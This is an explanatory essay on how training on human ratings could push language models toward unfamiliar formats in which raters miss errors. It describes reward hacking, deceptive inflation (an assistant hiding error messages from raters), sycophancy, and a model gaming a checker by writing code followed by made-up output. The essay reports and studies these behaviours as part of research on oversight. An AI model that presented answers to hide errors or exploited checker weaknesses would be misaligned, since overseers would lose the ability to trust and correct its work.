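# Unfamiliar output formats and errors that human raters miss

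## How an error that a rater misses enters training

Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read a model's answers and say which they prefer, and training then shifts the model towards answers like the ones they chose. A well-known weakness of this method is that people overlook errors, and an answer with an unnoticed error can receive as much reward as a correct one. Some structures, notations and framings may make errors harder to find, and training on ratings might push a model towards them without anyone intending it.

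A small invented example shows the concern. A school buys 7 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 38 pencils to the art room and shares the rest equally among 10 classes. How many does each class get? One solution runs:

1. 7 boxes of 24 pencils make 7 × 24 = 158 pencils.
2. After the art room takes its share, 158 − 38 = 120 remain.
3. Each class gets 120 ÷ 10 = 12 pencils.

Another solution fills in an abstract template:

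> Let s = (n, u, r, k) = (7, 24, 38, 10), and define α(s) = nu, β(s) = α(s) − r and γ(s) = β(s)/k. Then (α, β, γ)(s) = (158, 120, 12), so each class gets γ(s) = 12.

Both the numbered steps and the template give 7 times 24 as 158. The correct product is 168, so the right answer is 13. The numbered steps show the two factors next to their product. To check the multiplication in the template, a reader must first work out that 158 is the value of α, that α means n times u, and that n and u are the first two entries of s.

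*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) set a 45-second limit for people judging solutions to grade-school word problems. With that limit, raters might miss the slip more often in the template than in the other version. But the odd layout could also make them more careful, and a mathematician may read the template no more slowly. Anyone who ignores the solution and does the sum gets 13 either way, though this stops being feasible once an answer is long enough.

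### From a rating to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which has three steps. First, developers fine-tune a language model on questions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Next, the model writes several answers to one prompt, raters compare them, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. Finally, the language model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

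The reward model receives little information about a rater's choice. Lambert describes rating scales with five or eight grades, from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers commonly reduce to a single bit recording which answer won. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such comparisons may hide how strong a preference was. They also leave out the reason for it. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and that sometimes all of them are wrong.

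The usual reward model gives each answer a number r and turns the difference between two numbers into a predicted choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the scores only to the extent that it affected the raters' choices.

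The last step then looks for a language model π that makes the following quantity large:

average of r(answer) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this step, KL measures how far the new model's output probabilities differ from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty for this change. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

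In the pencil problem, suppose that one rater sees the numbered solution, notices that 158 is wrong and rejects it, while another sees the template, runs out of time and approves it. (A rater who saw both would have an easier task, since finding the slip in one shows that 12 is wrong in both.) The reward model receives two texts with the same claims and opposite verdicts. It can tell them apart only by their presentation, so if such pairs recur, it will learn to score templates higher. In the final step, the language model writes solutions to thousands of other problems, which no person reads, and those that resemble the template are slightly reinforced. The model learns almost nothing from the slip itself, because 7 × 24 may never come up again, but the template fits any word problem. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that what a grader rewards in the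 form of an answer carries over to new questions, at least when the grader is a language model.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures of an answer. The first is whether it meets the developers' goal, such as being correct. Establishing this usually takes experts without a time limit, which costs too much for training at scale. The second is the verdict of individual people under time pressure, and the third is the automatic score that stands in for those people during training. The template solution gets 0 for correctness and 1 from the hurried rater, and its automatic score is high because that score imitates the rater's verdict. Any weakness of the raters can enter training this way.

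In practice, developers update the comparisons and the reward model repeatedly, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so a later round may correct a bad habit or reinforce it. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, drop the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. That removes one place where distortions can enter, but a response with a missed error still enters the data as the preferred one. Lambert counts verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that pass from raters to models, and considers them easier to detect and correct than a preference for flattery. That is somewhat reassuring for lists and headings, which a program can count, but it is less clear that it applies to an unusual notation nobody thought to look for.

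Human ratings are also no longer the only source of reward. When a sum has a known result, developers can compare the final answer with the key, so a wrong answer such as 12 fails whatever its layout. Ratings matter more where no such check exists. Even there, language models supply many of the judgements, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, summarise what each user seems to want, and rate and critique a set of generated replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox's outlet that it also uses human review.

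The time raters get varies widely. Wen and colleagues allowed 3 minutes for a question about a long passage and 10 for a computer program. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) spent about seven minutes on each comparison of two long answers to a deliberately hard query. Commercial conditions are harder to observe from outside. In a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, reported in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, more than half of those with a set time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. This is a union's report of workers' opinions, and their tasks go well beyond rating chatbots, but it gives no reason to assume that raters have plenty of time to check answers.

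### What counts as a missed error

A rater is a person whose judgements of a model's answers are used to train or evaluate the model. The format of an answer is its structure, notation, layout, order and framing, as distinct from its claims. Lambert uses the word more narrowly, for structure, and discusses tone as part of style. The two pencil solutions make all the same claims in different formats.

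When a rater approves a correct answer, that is a true positive; when a rater approves a wrong one, that is a false positive. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they approve. A false alarm is an error that a rater reports in an answer that has none. (Psychologists often use "false alarm" for any false positive. Here "positive" means approval, so the two are different mistakes.)

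Neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate means much alone, because a format can change how willing raters are to approve any answer. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones, separately from that willingness. It equals z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance along the standard bell curve. The following figures are invented and assume a rater who sees 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in each case.

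| Case | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 90 | 30 | 1.8 |
| Template, rater more lenient | 96 | 50 | 1.8 |
| Template, rater more suspicious | 70 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Template, rater less able to tell | 80 | 50 | 0.8 |

The template made errors harder to detect only in the last row. But the lenient rater approves just as many wrong answers, and the reward model would learn from those approvals too. A suspicious rater has the opposite effect, rejecting even good templates and teaching the model to avoid them. A rater can also reach the right verdict for a poor reason, since someone may reject the template because it looks odd, without noticing 158. An experimenter has to ask raters where the error is to learn whether they found it.

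Legibility is how reliably and quickly a reader can tell from an answer itself whether it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues define it precisely by two conditions borrowed from the theory of proofs. Completeness requires the checker to accept a helpful model's correct solutions. Soundness requires that no model of the same class, even one built to deceive, can make the checker accept a wrong solution. Both conditions hold only approximately with people and language models. Legibility in this sense always depends on who is checking, and it does not describe how the model arrived at its answer. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, apply the concept to AI checkers less capable than the model that wrote the answer.

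### Unfamiliar, unreadable and polished text

An unfamiliar format is one that a given rater has seldom read or checked before, and it may be well written. The template above is familiar to someone who works with functions all day but hard to understand for someone who last saw them at school. The second person may still find an accountant's ledger easier to read than the first does. Unfamiliarity therefore depends on both the text and the reader, and practice can reduce it.

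Wen and colleagues cite a summarising program from 2017 whose training rewarded word overlap with reference summaries, and which came to write barely readable summaries. They argue that such failures do less harm because people who recognise bad output can reject it. This seems sound as long as raters feel free to reject what they cannot follow, but a rater who assumes that the machine knows better may not feel free to do so.

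Raters can also miss errors in fluent, confident text in a familiar format. The numbered pencil solution is an example if a hurried reader approves it. Wen and colleagues list assertiveness, flattery and length among the qualities that get flawed answers approved, and none of these depends on an unfamiliar format. So if raters approve more wrong answers after training, the cause may be more persuasive writing rather than a change in format.

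Unfamiliarity and polish can occur together. Greek letters, for example, slow checking and may also make the text seem expert. One way to separate the two effects is to give the same text to raters who know the notation well. Unfamiliarity was at least part of the cause if these raters find the error within the same time limit, but not if they miss it as often as other raters do.

### Selection without intent

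Training can teach a model to write convincing wrong answers even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. This only requires that the model varies how it presents its answers, that raters miss errors more often in certain formats, and that the update favours whatever scored well. The model may have no information that 158 is wrong. A model could also hide an error deliberately, by representing it as an error and choosing a presentation because a rater will then overlook it.

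Kirchner and colleagues instructed a "sneaky" model to give wrong but convincing solutions. In one variant, its reward equals a checker's score when its solution is wrong and a fixed low value when the solution is right, so training favors errors that the checker misses. Another of their rewards equals the checker's score whether or not the solution is correct. Ordinary RLHF resembles this second design, under which a wrong answer gets the same reward as an equally convincing correct one.

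The general term for such outcomes is reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts rather than improving the intended outcome. That definition does not require a plan. In a well-known case that Wen and colleagues include in their comparison, a program trained on a boat-racing game steered in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly because hits earned points, which can be explained without assuming that the program wanted to cheat. Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it, which leaves open what, if anything, the model intends.

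If trained models write answers that are harder to check, that alone doesn't show deceit. A model's answers may be hard to check even when a search of its written reasoning finds no scheme to deceive.

### Two links to test

The concern joins two claims, and each can be false while the other is true.

The first is that format lowers error detection. An experimenter can test this without training a model by keeping the claims and errors fixed, changing only the presentation, and measuring how well raters with realistic time limits tell correct answers from wrong ones. The two pencil solutions would serve as one item, alongside correct versions in both formats, which help distinguish raters who find errors from those who distrust all templates.

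The second claim is that training on ratings moves models towards unfamiliar formats that conceal errors. Testing this requires comparing a model's answers before and after training, and showing that the presentation changed and that this change, rather than subtler mistakes or better rhetoric, explains why raters miss errors. The claim could be false even if these formats conceal errors very well, because raters may dislike them enough to mark them down, or the model may never write one for a rater to approve. No known experiment has tested the whole sequence, in which training on ratings leads a model to use an unfamiliar format and raters then miss errors because of it.

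## When training rewards a format that hides errors

Suppose a model can answer the same questions in a familiar or an unfamiliar format. Training on ratings favours the format that raters approve more often, which depends on how they rate both correct and wrong answers. The rates in the following calculations are illustrative, and real rates vary with the task and the raters.

### The approval rate of a format

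Let p be the share of answers that are correct, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Raters then approve this share of all answers:

approval = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time in both formats. In the familiar format, raters approve 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the overall approval rate is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.66. In the unfamiliar format, they approve slightly fewer correct answers (85%) but twice as many wrong ones (60%), so the rate is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.75. If each approval gives a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.09 higher in the unfamiliar format, although the answers are no more likely to be correct. Of the approved answers, 32% are wrong in the unfamiliar format, compared with 18% in the familiar one.

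To reach 0.75 approval in the familiar format, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 60% to 75%, which is probably harder than changing its notation. Switching to the unfamiliar format could raise approval even if it made the model less accurate, because accuracy there would have to fall to 24% before approval dropped back to 0.66.

The unfamiliar format's advantage depends on how hard the questions are. It raises approval by 30 percentage points on wrong answers and lowers it by 5 on correct ones, so if the model answers a fraction p of questions correctly, the average advantage is 0.30 × (1 − p) − 0.05 × p. This is positive only when p is below about 0.86. When the model is right 95% of the time, the familiar format's average approval is about 3 points higher. When it is right only 20% of the time, the unfamiliar format's is 23 points higher. The risk is greatest on tasks the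 model often gets wrong, because there are more errors for raters to miss.

### Poor detection and leniency

The raters in this example detect fewer errors in the unfamiliar format, and they are also more inclined to accept an output when unsure. Sensitivity (d′) measures only the first change, and it falls from 1.81 in the familiar format to 0.78 in the unfamiliar one.

Suppose instead that the unfamiliar format makes raters suspicious, so that they approve only 60% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. Their d′ is 0.38, so they distinguish correct answers from wrong ones even less well. Yet their overall approval rate falls to 0.54, so training would steer the model away from the format. The table also includes one case in which only sensitivity changes and one in which only leniency changes.

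| Format and raters | Correct approved | Wrong approved | d′ | Approval at p = 0.6 | Beats the familiar format if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | 0.66 | – |
| Unfamiliar, less sensitive and more lenient | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.75 | p < 0.86 |
| Unfamiliar, less sensitive and suspicious | 60% | 45% | 0.38 | 0.54 | p < 0.33 |
| Unfamiliar, only less sensitive | 72% | 58% | 0.38 | 0.66 | p < 0.61 |
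| Unfamiliar, only more lenient | 96% | 50% | 1.75 | 0.78 | always |

At p = 0.6, the formats have nearly the same approval rate when raters get worse at detecting errors but are no more inclined to approve answers than before. Leniency has a much larger effect. Raters who detect errors almost as well as before, but approve more of everything, raise the approval rate to 0.78. So on moderately difficult questions, training rewards the unfamiliar format only if raters are also more lenient towards it, and whether they are is a question for psychology.

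Suspicion protects less well on very hard questions. The suspicious raters still approve more wrong answers in the unfamiliar format than in the familiar one (45% against 30%). If the model is right less than a third of the time, these extra approvals outnumber the correct answers that the raters reject, and the unfamiliar format gets more approvals overall.

### Random mistakes and mistakes tied to a format

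Every rater makes mistakes, but many of those mistakes do little harm. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use the same two rates to express the expected reward and work out how training proceeds when a checker passes or fails each answer. The outcome depends on the difference TPR − FPR. If this difference is positive and the same for all answers, training eventually eliminates wrong answers, and the checker's mistakes only slow this down.

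Experiments with randomly added mistakes are broadly consistent with this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write programs using a checker that rejected 5% of correct programs. When the share of wrong programs it accepted rose from 5% to 50%, the best score fell only from 0.892 to 0.878.

In the pencil-and-paper example above, TPR − FPR is 0.60 in the familiar format and 0.25 in the unfamiliar one. Both are positive, so training still favours correct answers within each format. But in the familiar format, an extra 10 percentage points of accuracy raises expected reward by only 0.06, while switching to the unfamiliar format raises it by 0.09. A model cannot gain reward this way from raters' random mistakes, because it cannot learn to cause them.

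In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on sums of decimal numbers. They altered an accurate checker so that it approved any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began to write solutions as computer code, followed by made-up output. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that accuracy with "python" ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the accurate checker.

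The "python" result is close to the concern about formats, since a checking mistake tied to one word changed the whole presentation of the answers. It is also an extreme case, because the checker was a program that approved every answer containing the word. Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-token phrases and found that whether a phrase spread depended mostly on how often the model used it initially and whether answers containing it tended to be correct. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers usually faded. This counts against the idea that a rare format could easily spread while making the model much less accurate, even if the approval formula allows it.

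Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. To measure how much of a model's reward came from wording, one study in their survey rephrased the answers of a model trained against an automatic judge of reasoning steps. Rephrasing removed 43% of the model's gain in reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) offers a counterexample from naturally occurring mistakes in tests for computer programs. The loose tests inflated the training reward, but false positives did not grow over 800 training steps and accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

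### How a small edge grows

Training can amplify even a modest-looking edge of 0.09. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026). If all answers in a format have the same reward, the format's share is multiplied by that same factor before rescaling.

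With β = 0.02, an edge of 0.09 multiplies the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar answers by exp(0.09/0.02), or about 90. If the model initially uses the unfamiliar format for 1% of its answers, training raises the ratio from 1:99 to about 90:99, and the format's share rises to about 48%.

The result is very sensitive to β. The share rises only to 2.4% when β = 0.1, but to 99% when β = 0.01. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that when β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the starting model.

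How common the unfamiliar format becomes also depends on the difficulty of the question. At β = 0.02, the format would shrink from 1% to 0.2% on questions that the model gets right 95% of the time, and grow to more than 99% on questions that it gets right 20% of the time. A model can learn such a split. In controlled tasks, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning matched each kind of problem to the reasoning pattern that worked best for it. Developers who looked only at answers to easy questions might miss the format's growth on hard ones.

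However, the jump to 48% depends on the strong assumption that every answer in a format gets the same reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the exact multiplier for a group of answers is the average of exp(reward/β) within the group. Using a single reward for each format is reasonable if the reward model recognises the format but cannot predict which answers raters will reject. At the other extreme, if the reward model predicted every verdict perfectly and scored each answer 1 or 0, the ideal solution would consist almost entirely of approved answers in both formats. The unfamiliar format's share would then grow only by the ratio of the two approval rates, 0.75 to 0.66, from 1% to about 1.1%. Actual reward models fall between these extremes.

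Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For about 30–40% of the prompts, reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than answers that corrected the user. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more answers, the chosen one agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. These results support the mechanism for sycophancy, which is a different trait from using a format that hides errors.

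Reinforcement learning can quickly lead a model to use one format almost exclusively, and that format isn't always the most accurate. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical texts whose solutions came in recognisable formats, two based on code and one in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Within one pass over the questions, the models settled on a single format. In one run, a format rose from 28% of answers to nearly all of them, overtaking another that had started at 62%. In a similar run, the original training data contained twice as much of the overtaken format. The model settled on that format instead, although its answers had been less accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model preserved some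 variety. The experiments did not involve human raters.

### What holds an unfamiliar format back

Training cannot reward a format that the model never writes. In the calculation above, a starting probability of zero stays at zero when multiplied by 90, and Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion about types of answer that start with zero probability. A very rare format also needs more than one small advantage to become common, since a factor of 90 raises it from one answer in 10,000 to only about 0.9%.

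Reinforcement learning might produce a new notation by building it from familiar parts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that this training mainly makes existing behaviour more likely, but *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that it can also build strategies from weaker ingredients, such as single steps and short chains of them. Strong training pressure can also make unusual presentations more common. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected all answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. Another learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

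Another obstacle is that the reward model must predict how raters would judge a format absent from its data. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models were brittle under small changes that preserved the meaning of an answer or the ranking of a pair. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the benchmark's 28 kinds of edit include swapping the usual answer format for another. A reward model may score an unfamiliar format low and stop it before any rater sees it. It may also score the format high by accident, and training then spreads a format that no rater has approved, at least until new ratings correct the mistake.

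Having raters compare two answers can also limit an unfamiliar format's advantage. If raters judged each answer separately, they might approve one, both or neither. If they chose the one they approved and tossed a coin in the other cases, an unfamiliar format with an approval rate 9 percentage points higher would win 54.5% of the time. But a rater who sees both answers has more information. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and a clear solution may make the error in an obscure one easier to spot.

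A format that wins most comparisons can still earn a lower average reward if its occasional losses are decisive. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the usual reward formula fits the raters' choices, the average difference in reward between two groups depends on the average log-odds of winning, not the win rate. Suppose the unfamiliar format wins 60% of the time on nine question types out of ten, and 1% of the time on the tenth, where the rival answer exposes its errors. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are slightly negative, so its average reward is lower. Only comparisons between the unfamiliar format and plain steps can reveal this, because comparing two answers in the unfamiliar format doesn't show how that format fares against plain steps.

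Showing raters a second answer for comparison does not always help either. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that the two items compared may be the worst two available. It also notes that separate ratings have a drawback, since a single approval can mean different things to different people. The evidence on language models as judges is mixed. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that features such as assertiveness and length skewed their judgments more when they compared answers than when they scored each one separately. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found comparisons much more reliable than scores on a general rubric, but the order of the answers biased the results by more than the typical difference under study. Human raters may behave differently from the models in either study.

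### Raters who cannot see everything

The approval formula takes raters' mistakes as given, whereas *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives them from missing information. In this theory, an AI system sees all of its situation, but the rater sees only part of what happens. The rater forms a belief about the rest and judges the system's behaviour by its expected value under that belief.

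The theory assumes one rater with fixed goals, who tends to choose whatever seems better and does so more reliably when the difference is large. Its main result also assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that developers have unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues accept that people do not really choose this way, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

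Under these conditions, RLHF maximises how good the system's behaviour looks to the rater. This differs from its true value by the rater's errors:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The two formats fit this equation if a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Overestimation is then the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and underestimation is the share that are correct but rejected. Both formats have a true value of 0.60, but the unfamiliar one has twice as much overestimation, and its apparent value is higher: 0.60 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.75, compared with 0.60 + 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.66 for the familiar format.

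Lang and colleagues prove that when the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour, the best-looking one must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the rater overestimates the system more than under the best behaviour, and the system's behaviour looks better. In "overjustification", the rater underestimates the system less than under the best behaviour, but the system's behaviour is worse. Moving from the best behaviour to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the gap between them must grow, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

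"When Your AIs Deceive You" illustrates deceptive inflation with an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who finds no mention of one program in the log has to guess whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks the assistant is unlikely enough to have hidden an error, training teaches it to hide errors. In simulations, the assistant's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

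Too much suspicion causes overjustification. For example, a successful software installation normally prints no message. If a rater distrusts the lack of a message, the assistant starts printing long logs that the rater would rather not read. Suspicious raters might similarly push a model to pad its answers with displays of work.

A format that hides errors misleads training when raters guess too generously about what they cannot check. Even with information missing, a rater who knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly would value answers correctly on average, though Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. For example, a rater who could not read the unfamiliar format at all, but knew that 60% of such answers were correct, would value each at 0.6 and give the format no advantage.

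The theory does not fit unfamiliar formats perfectly. It assumes that the rater sees only part of the solution, but a rater reading an obscure solution has all of it on the screen. One could count only what the rater takes in before time runs out, but this varies with skill and attention, so it could differ between readings of the same answer. The theory also assumes that the system sees everything, but a model that writes 7 × 24 = 158 may not know that the product is wrong.

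Lang and colleagues also ask whether developers could correct the reward by modelling what the rater believes. They tried this in four small simulations where standard training had failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. Even a perfect model of the rater may not be enough, because raters with different goals can make the same choices. For an unfamiliar format, developers would also need to know what raters assume about the lines they could not follow, and those assumptions can differ between raters.

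## How difficult and unfamiliar text changes judgement

Whether training spreads an unfamiliar format depends largely on whether raters become more lenient or more suspicious when they see it. Psychologists studied how people judge difficult text long before anyone tested this with AI answers, and their work suggests three reactions.

If the pencil solution is written as an abstract template, a rater may distrust it because it is hard to read, which would lower approval of correct and wrong templates alike. The difficulty could instead make the rater slow down and notice that 7 × 24 is not 158, in which case mainly the false positive rate would fall. Or the rater may fail to follow the template and approve it anyway, assuming that whoever writes like this knows the subject. Approval would then rise for both correct and wrong templates, and the two approval rates would move closer together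 because the rater is no longer checking much.

### Easy reading and judged truth

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half of the statements named well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some appeared in strong blue or red, others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the clear statements true more often than chance and the harder-to-see ones about as often as chance, which suggests that clear print increased belief somewhat and faint print did not reduce it. Training would have the same effect if faint print had reduced belief instead, since only the difference between the two formats matters.

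The usual explanation is that people find familiar things easy to process, so they take ease as a sign that they have met a claim before, and they tend to believe claims that seem familiar. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, add that a familiar claim also seems widely held. Judging claims this way is often sensible, because a fact has one true version and many false ones, so people probably hear the true version more often than any particular false one. But it can mislead them when a claim is easy to process because of the colour of the print.

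The effect of print is usually small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, compare studies by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, which is unrelated to sensitivity (d′). Reber and Schwarz's result is d = 0.13. In a later experiment with easy and difficult lettering, the effect was 0.12 and appeared only in combination with another factor. Repeating a statement has a much larger effect, averaging 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies. But in two other experiments on print, the effects were 0.51 and more than 1, so the estimates for print differ by a factor of ten.

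Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, varied both print contrast and repetition. Participants read a set of trivia statements, then judged reworded versions of them, mixed with new statements, in high or low contrast. On a six-point scale of truth, high contrast raised the average rating from 4.26 to 4.36 in one experiment and from 4.08 to 4.32 in another. Repetition of the content raised it from 4.09 to 4.52 and from 3.79 to 4.61. When participants rated how attractive the statements looked, contrast had a far larger effect than repetition. People seem to rely less on how easy a statement is to see when they have a better clue to whether it is true.

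In two online studies reported in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2024), participants read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. The paper's meta-analysis, which combines these studies with the published ones, suggests that even the small effect of colour contrast is less robust than psychologists had thought.

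Even a small effect, if it exists and is consistent, could keep an unfamiliar format rare during training. Suppose the format makes raters stricter by 0.13 on the bell-curve scale used for d′, without changing how well they tell right from wrong. Starting from the familiar format's rates, approval of correct answers would fall from 90% to about 88%, and approval of wrong ones from 30% to about 26%. For a model that is right 60% of the time, overall approval would fall from 66% to 63%. With a drift penalty of β = 0.02 and the same reward for every answer in a format, that drop would cut the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar answers to about a fifth of its starting value.

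Such distrust may not last, because people can learn to treat the same cue as a sign of truth. Silva and colleagues used a training method from earlier research in which participants judge easy statements and learn at once whether they were right. The true statements all appear in faint colours and the false ones in strong colours. In the earlier research, participants who then judged harder statements without feedback continued to treat faint print as a sign of truth. Silva and colleagues found that the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse. Raters who repeatedly learned that odd-looking answers were correct might similarly come to trust the odd look, although these experiments did not test ratings of AI answers.

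### Whether difficulty makes people read more carefully

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", people usually answer "two", even if they know that Noah built the Ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The leading explanation is that readers check only whether a sentence roughly matches what they remember, and look closely only if the match is poor. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received divine commands involving water, so the match is good enough. The illusion disappears when Nixon replaces Moses in the question.

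Song and Schwarz expected a hard-to-read font to make a question feel less familiar and so make people look more closely. They gave 32 students two questions, printed either in black Arial or in grey Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. They warned the students that some questions might be ill-formed and told them to write "can't say" for those. In Arial, 15 of 17 students answered "two" to the Moses question and one wrote "can't say". In Brush Script, 8 of 15 answered "two" and six wrote "can't say".

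The other question, which contained no error, asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The harder font reduced correct answers from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15, the same fall as for the wrong answer "two". A second experiment asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua (it was Jonah who was swallowed). The harder font reduced the share who named a fish or whale from 47% to 23%. Correct answers to the question about Switzerland fell from 63% to 50%, a difference that could easily be chance.

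These results can be read in two ways. If answering a question as posed counts as approving it, the harder font in the first experiment lowered approval of the sound and the flawed question equally, which looks like general caution rather than better detection. But no one called the Switzerland question ill-formed. Students who missed it wrote "don't know" or named another country, so on this reading the harder font led to more detected errors and no false alarms. If raters could only approve or reject, it would matter a great deal which they chose when they would otherwise have answered "don't know".

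In Song and Schwarz's experiments, readers were more likely to miss a false premise when the text was easy to read. They note the irony that someone trying to slip a false premise past readers would probably choose a presentation that obscures it. If the same held for AI answers, raters would be more likely to miss errors in clear, familiar formats.

Other researchers have since repeated the Moses question, with mixed results. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, put it to 539 people waiting for a fireworks display in Boston. Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested 52 people online in a preregistered student project, *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*.

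| Experiment | People | Warned of ill-formed questions | Missed the error, easy font | Missed the error, hard font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz, Moses | 32 | Yes | 88% | 53% |
| Song and Schwarz, Joshua | 60 | Yes | 47% | 23% |
| Meyer and colleagues, Moses | 539 | No | 69% | 66% |
| Allen and colleagues, Moses | 52 | Yes | 92% | 69% |

The largest experiment found almost no effect, but it was the only one that didn't warn participants. A hard-to-read font might help only people who already expect something to be wrong, and raters do expect errors, because finding them is part of their job. However, no one has tested this explanation, and the three favourable experiments had 144 participants in total. In the student project, the effect amounts to a difference of about six people. Even with a warning and the harder font, more than half of the participants missed the error in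 the Moses question in both experiments that used it.

The evidence against the idea that hard-to-read fonts improve performance is much stronger for reasoning problems. The idea became famous through an experiment in which 40 Princeton students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the test in small, grey italics solved 2.45 problems on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read it in a normal font.

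Meyer and colleagues pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. People solved an average of 1.43 problems in a normal font and 1.42 in a hard-to-read one, and the data rule out a benefit of more than about 0.05 problems. Only the original experiment had found a significant benefit. Its whole effect came from a single problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard-to-read font and 4 of 20 in the normal one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved that problem, so the normal-font group had probably done unusually badly by chance.

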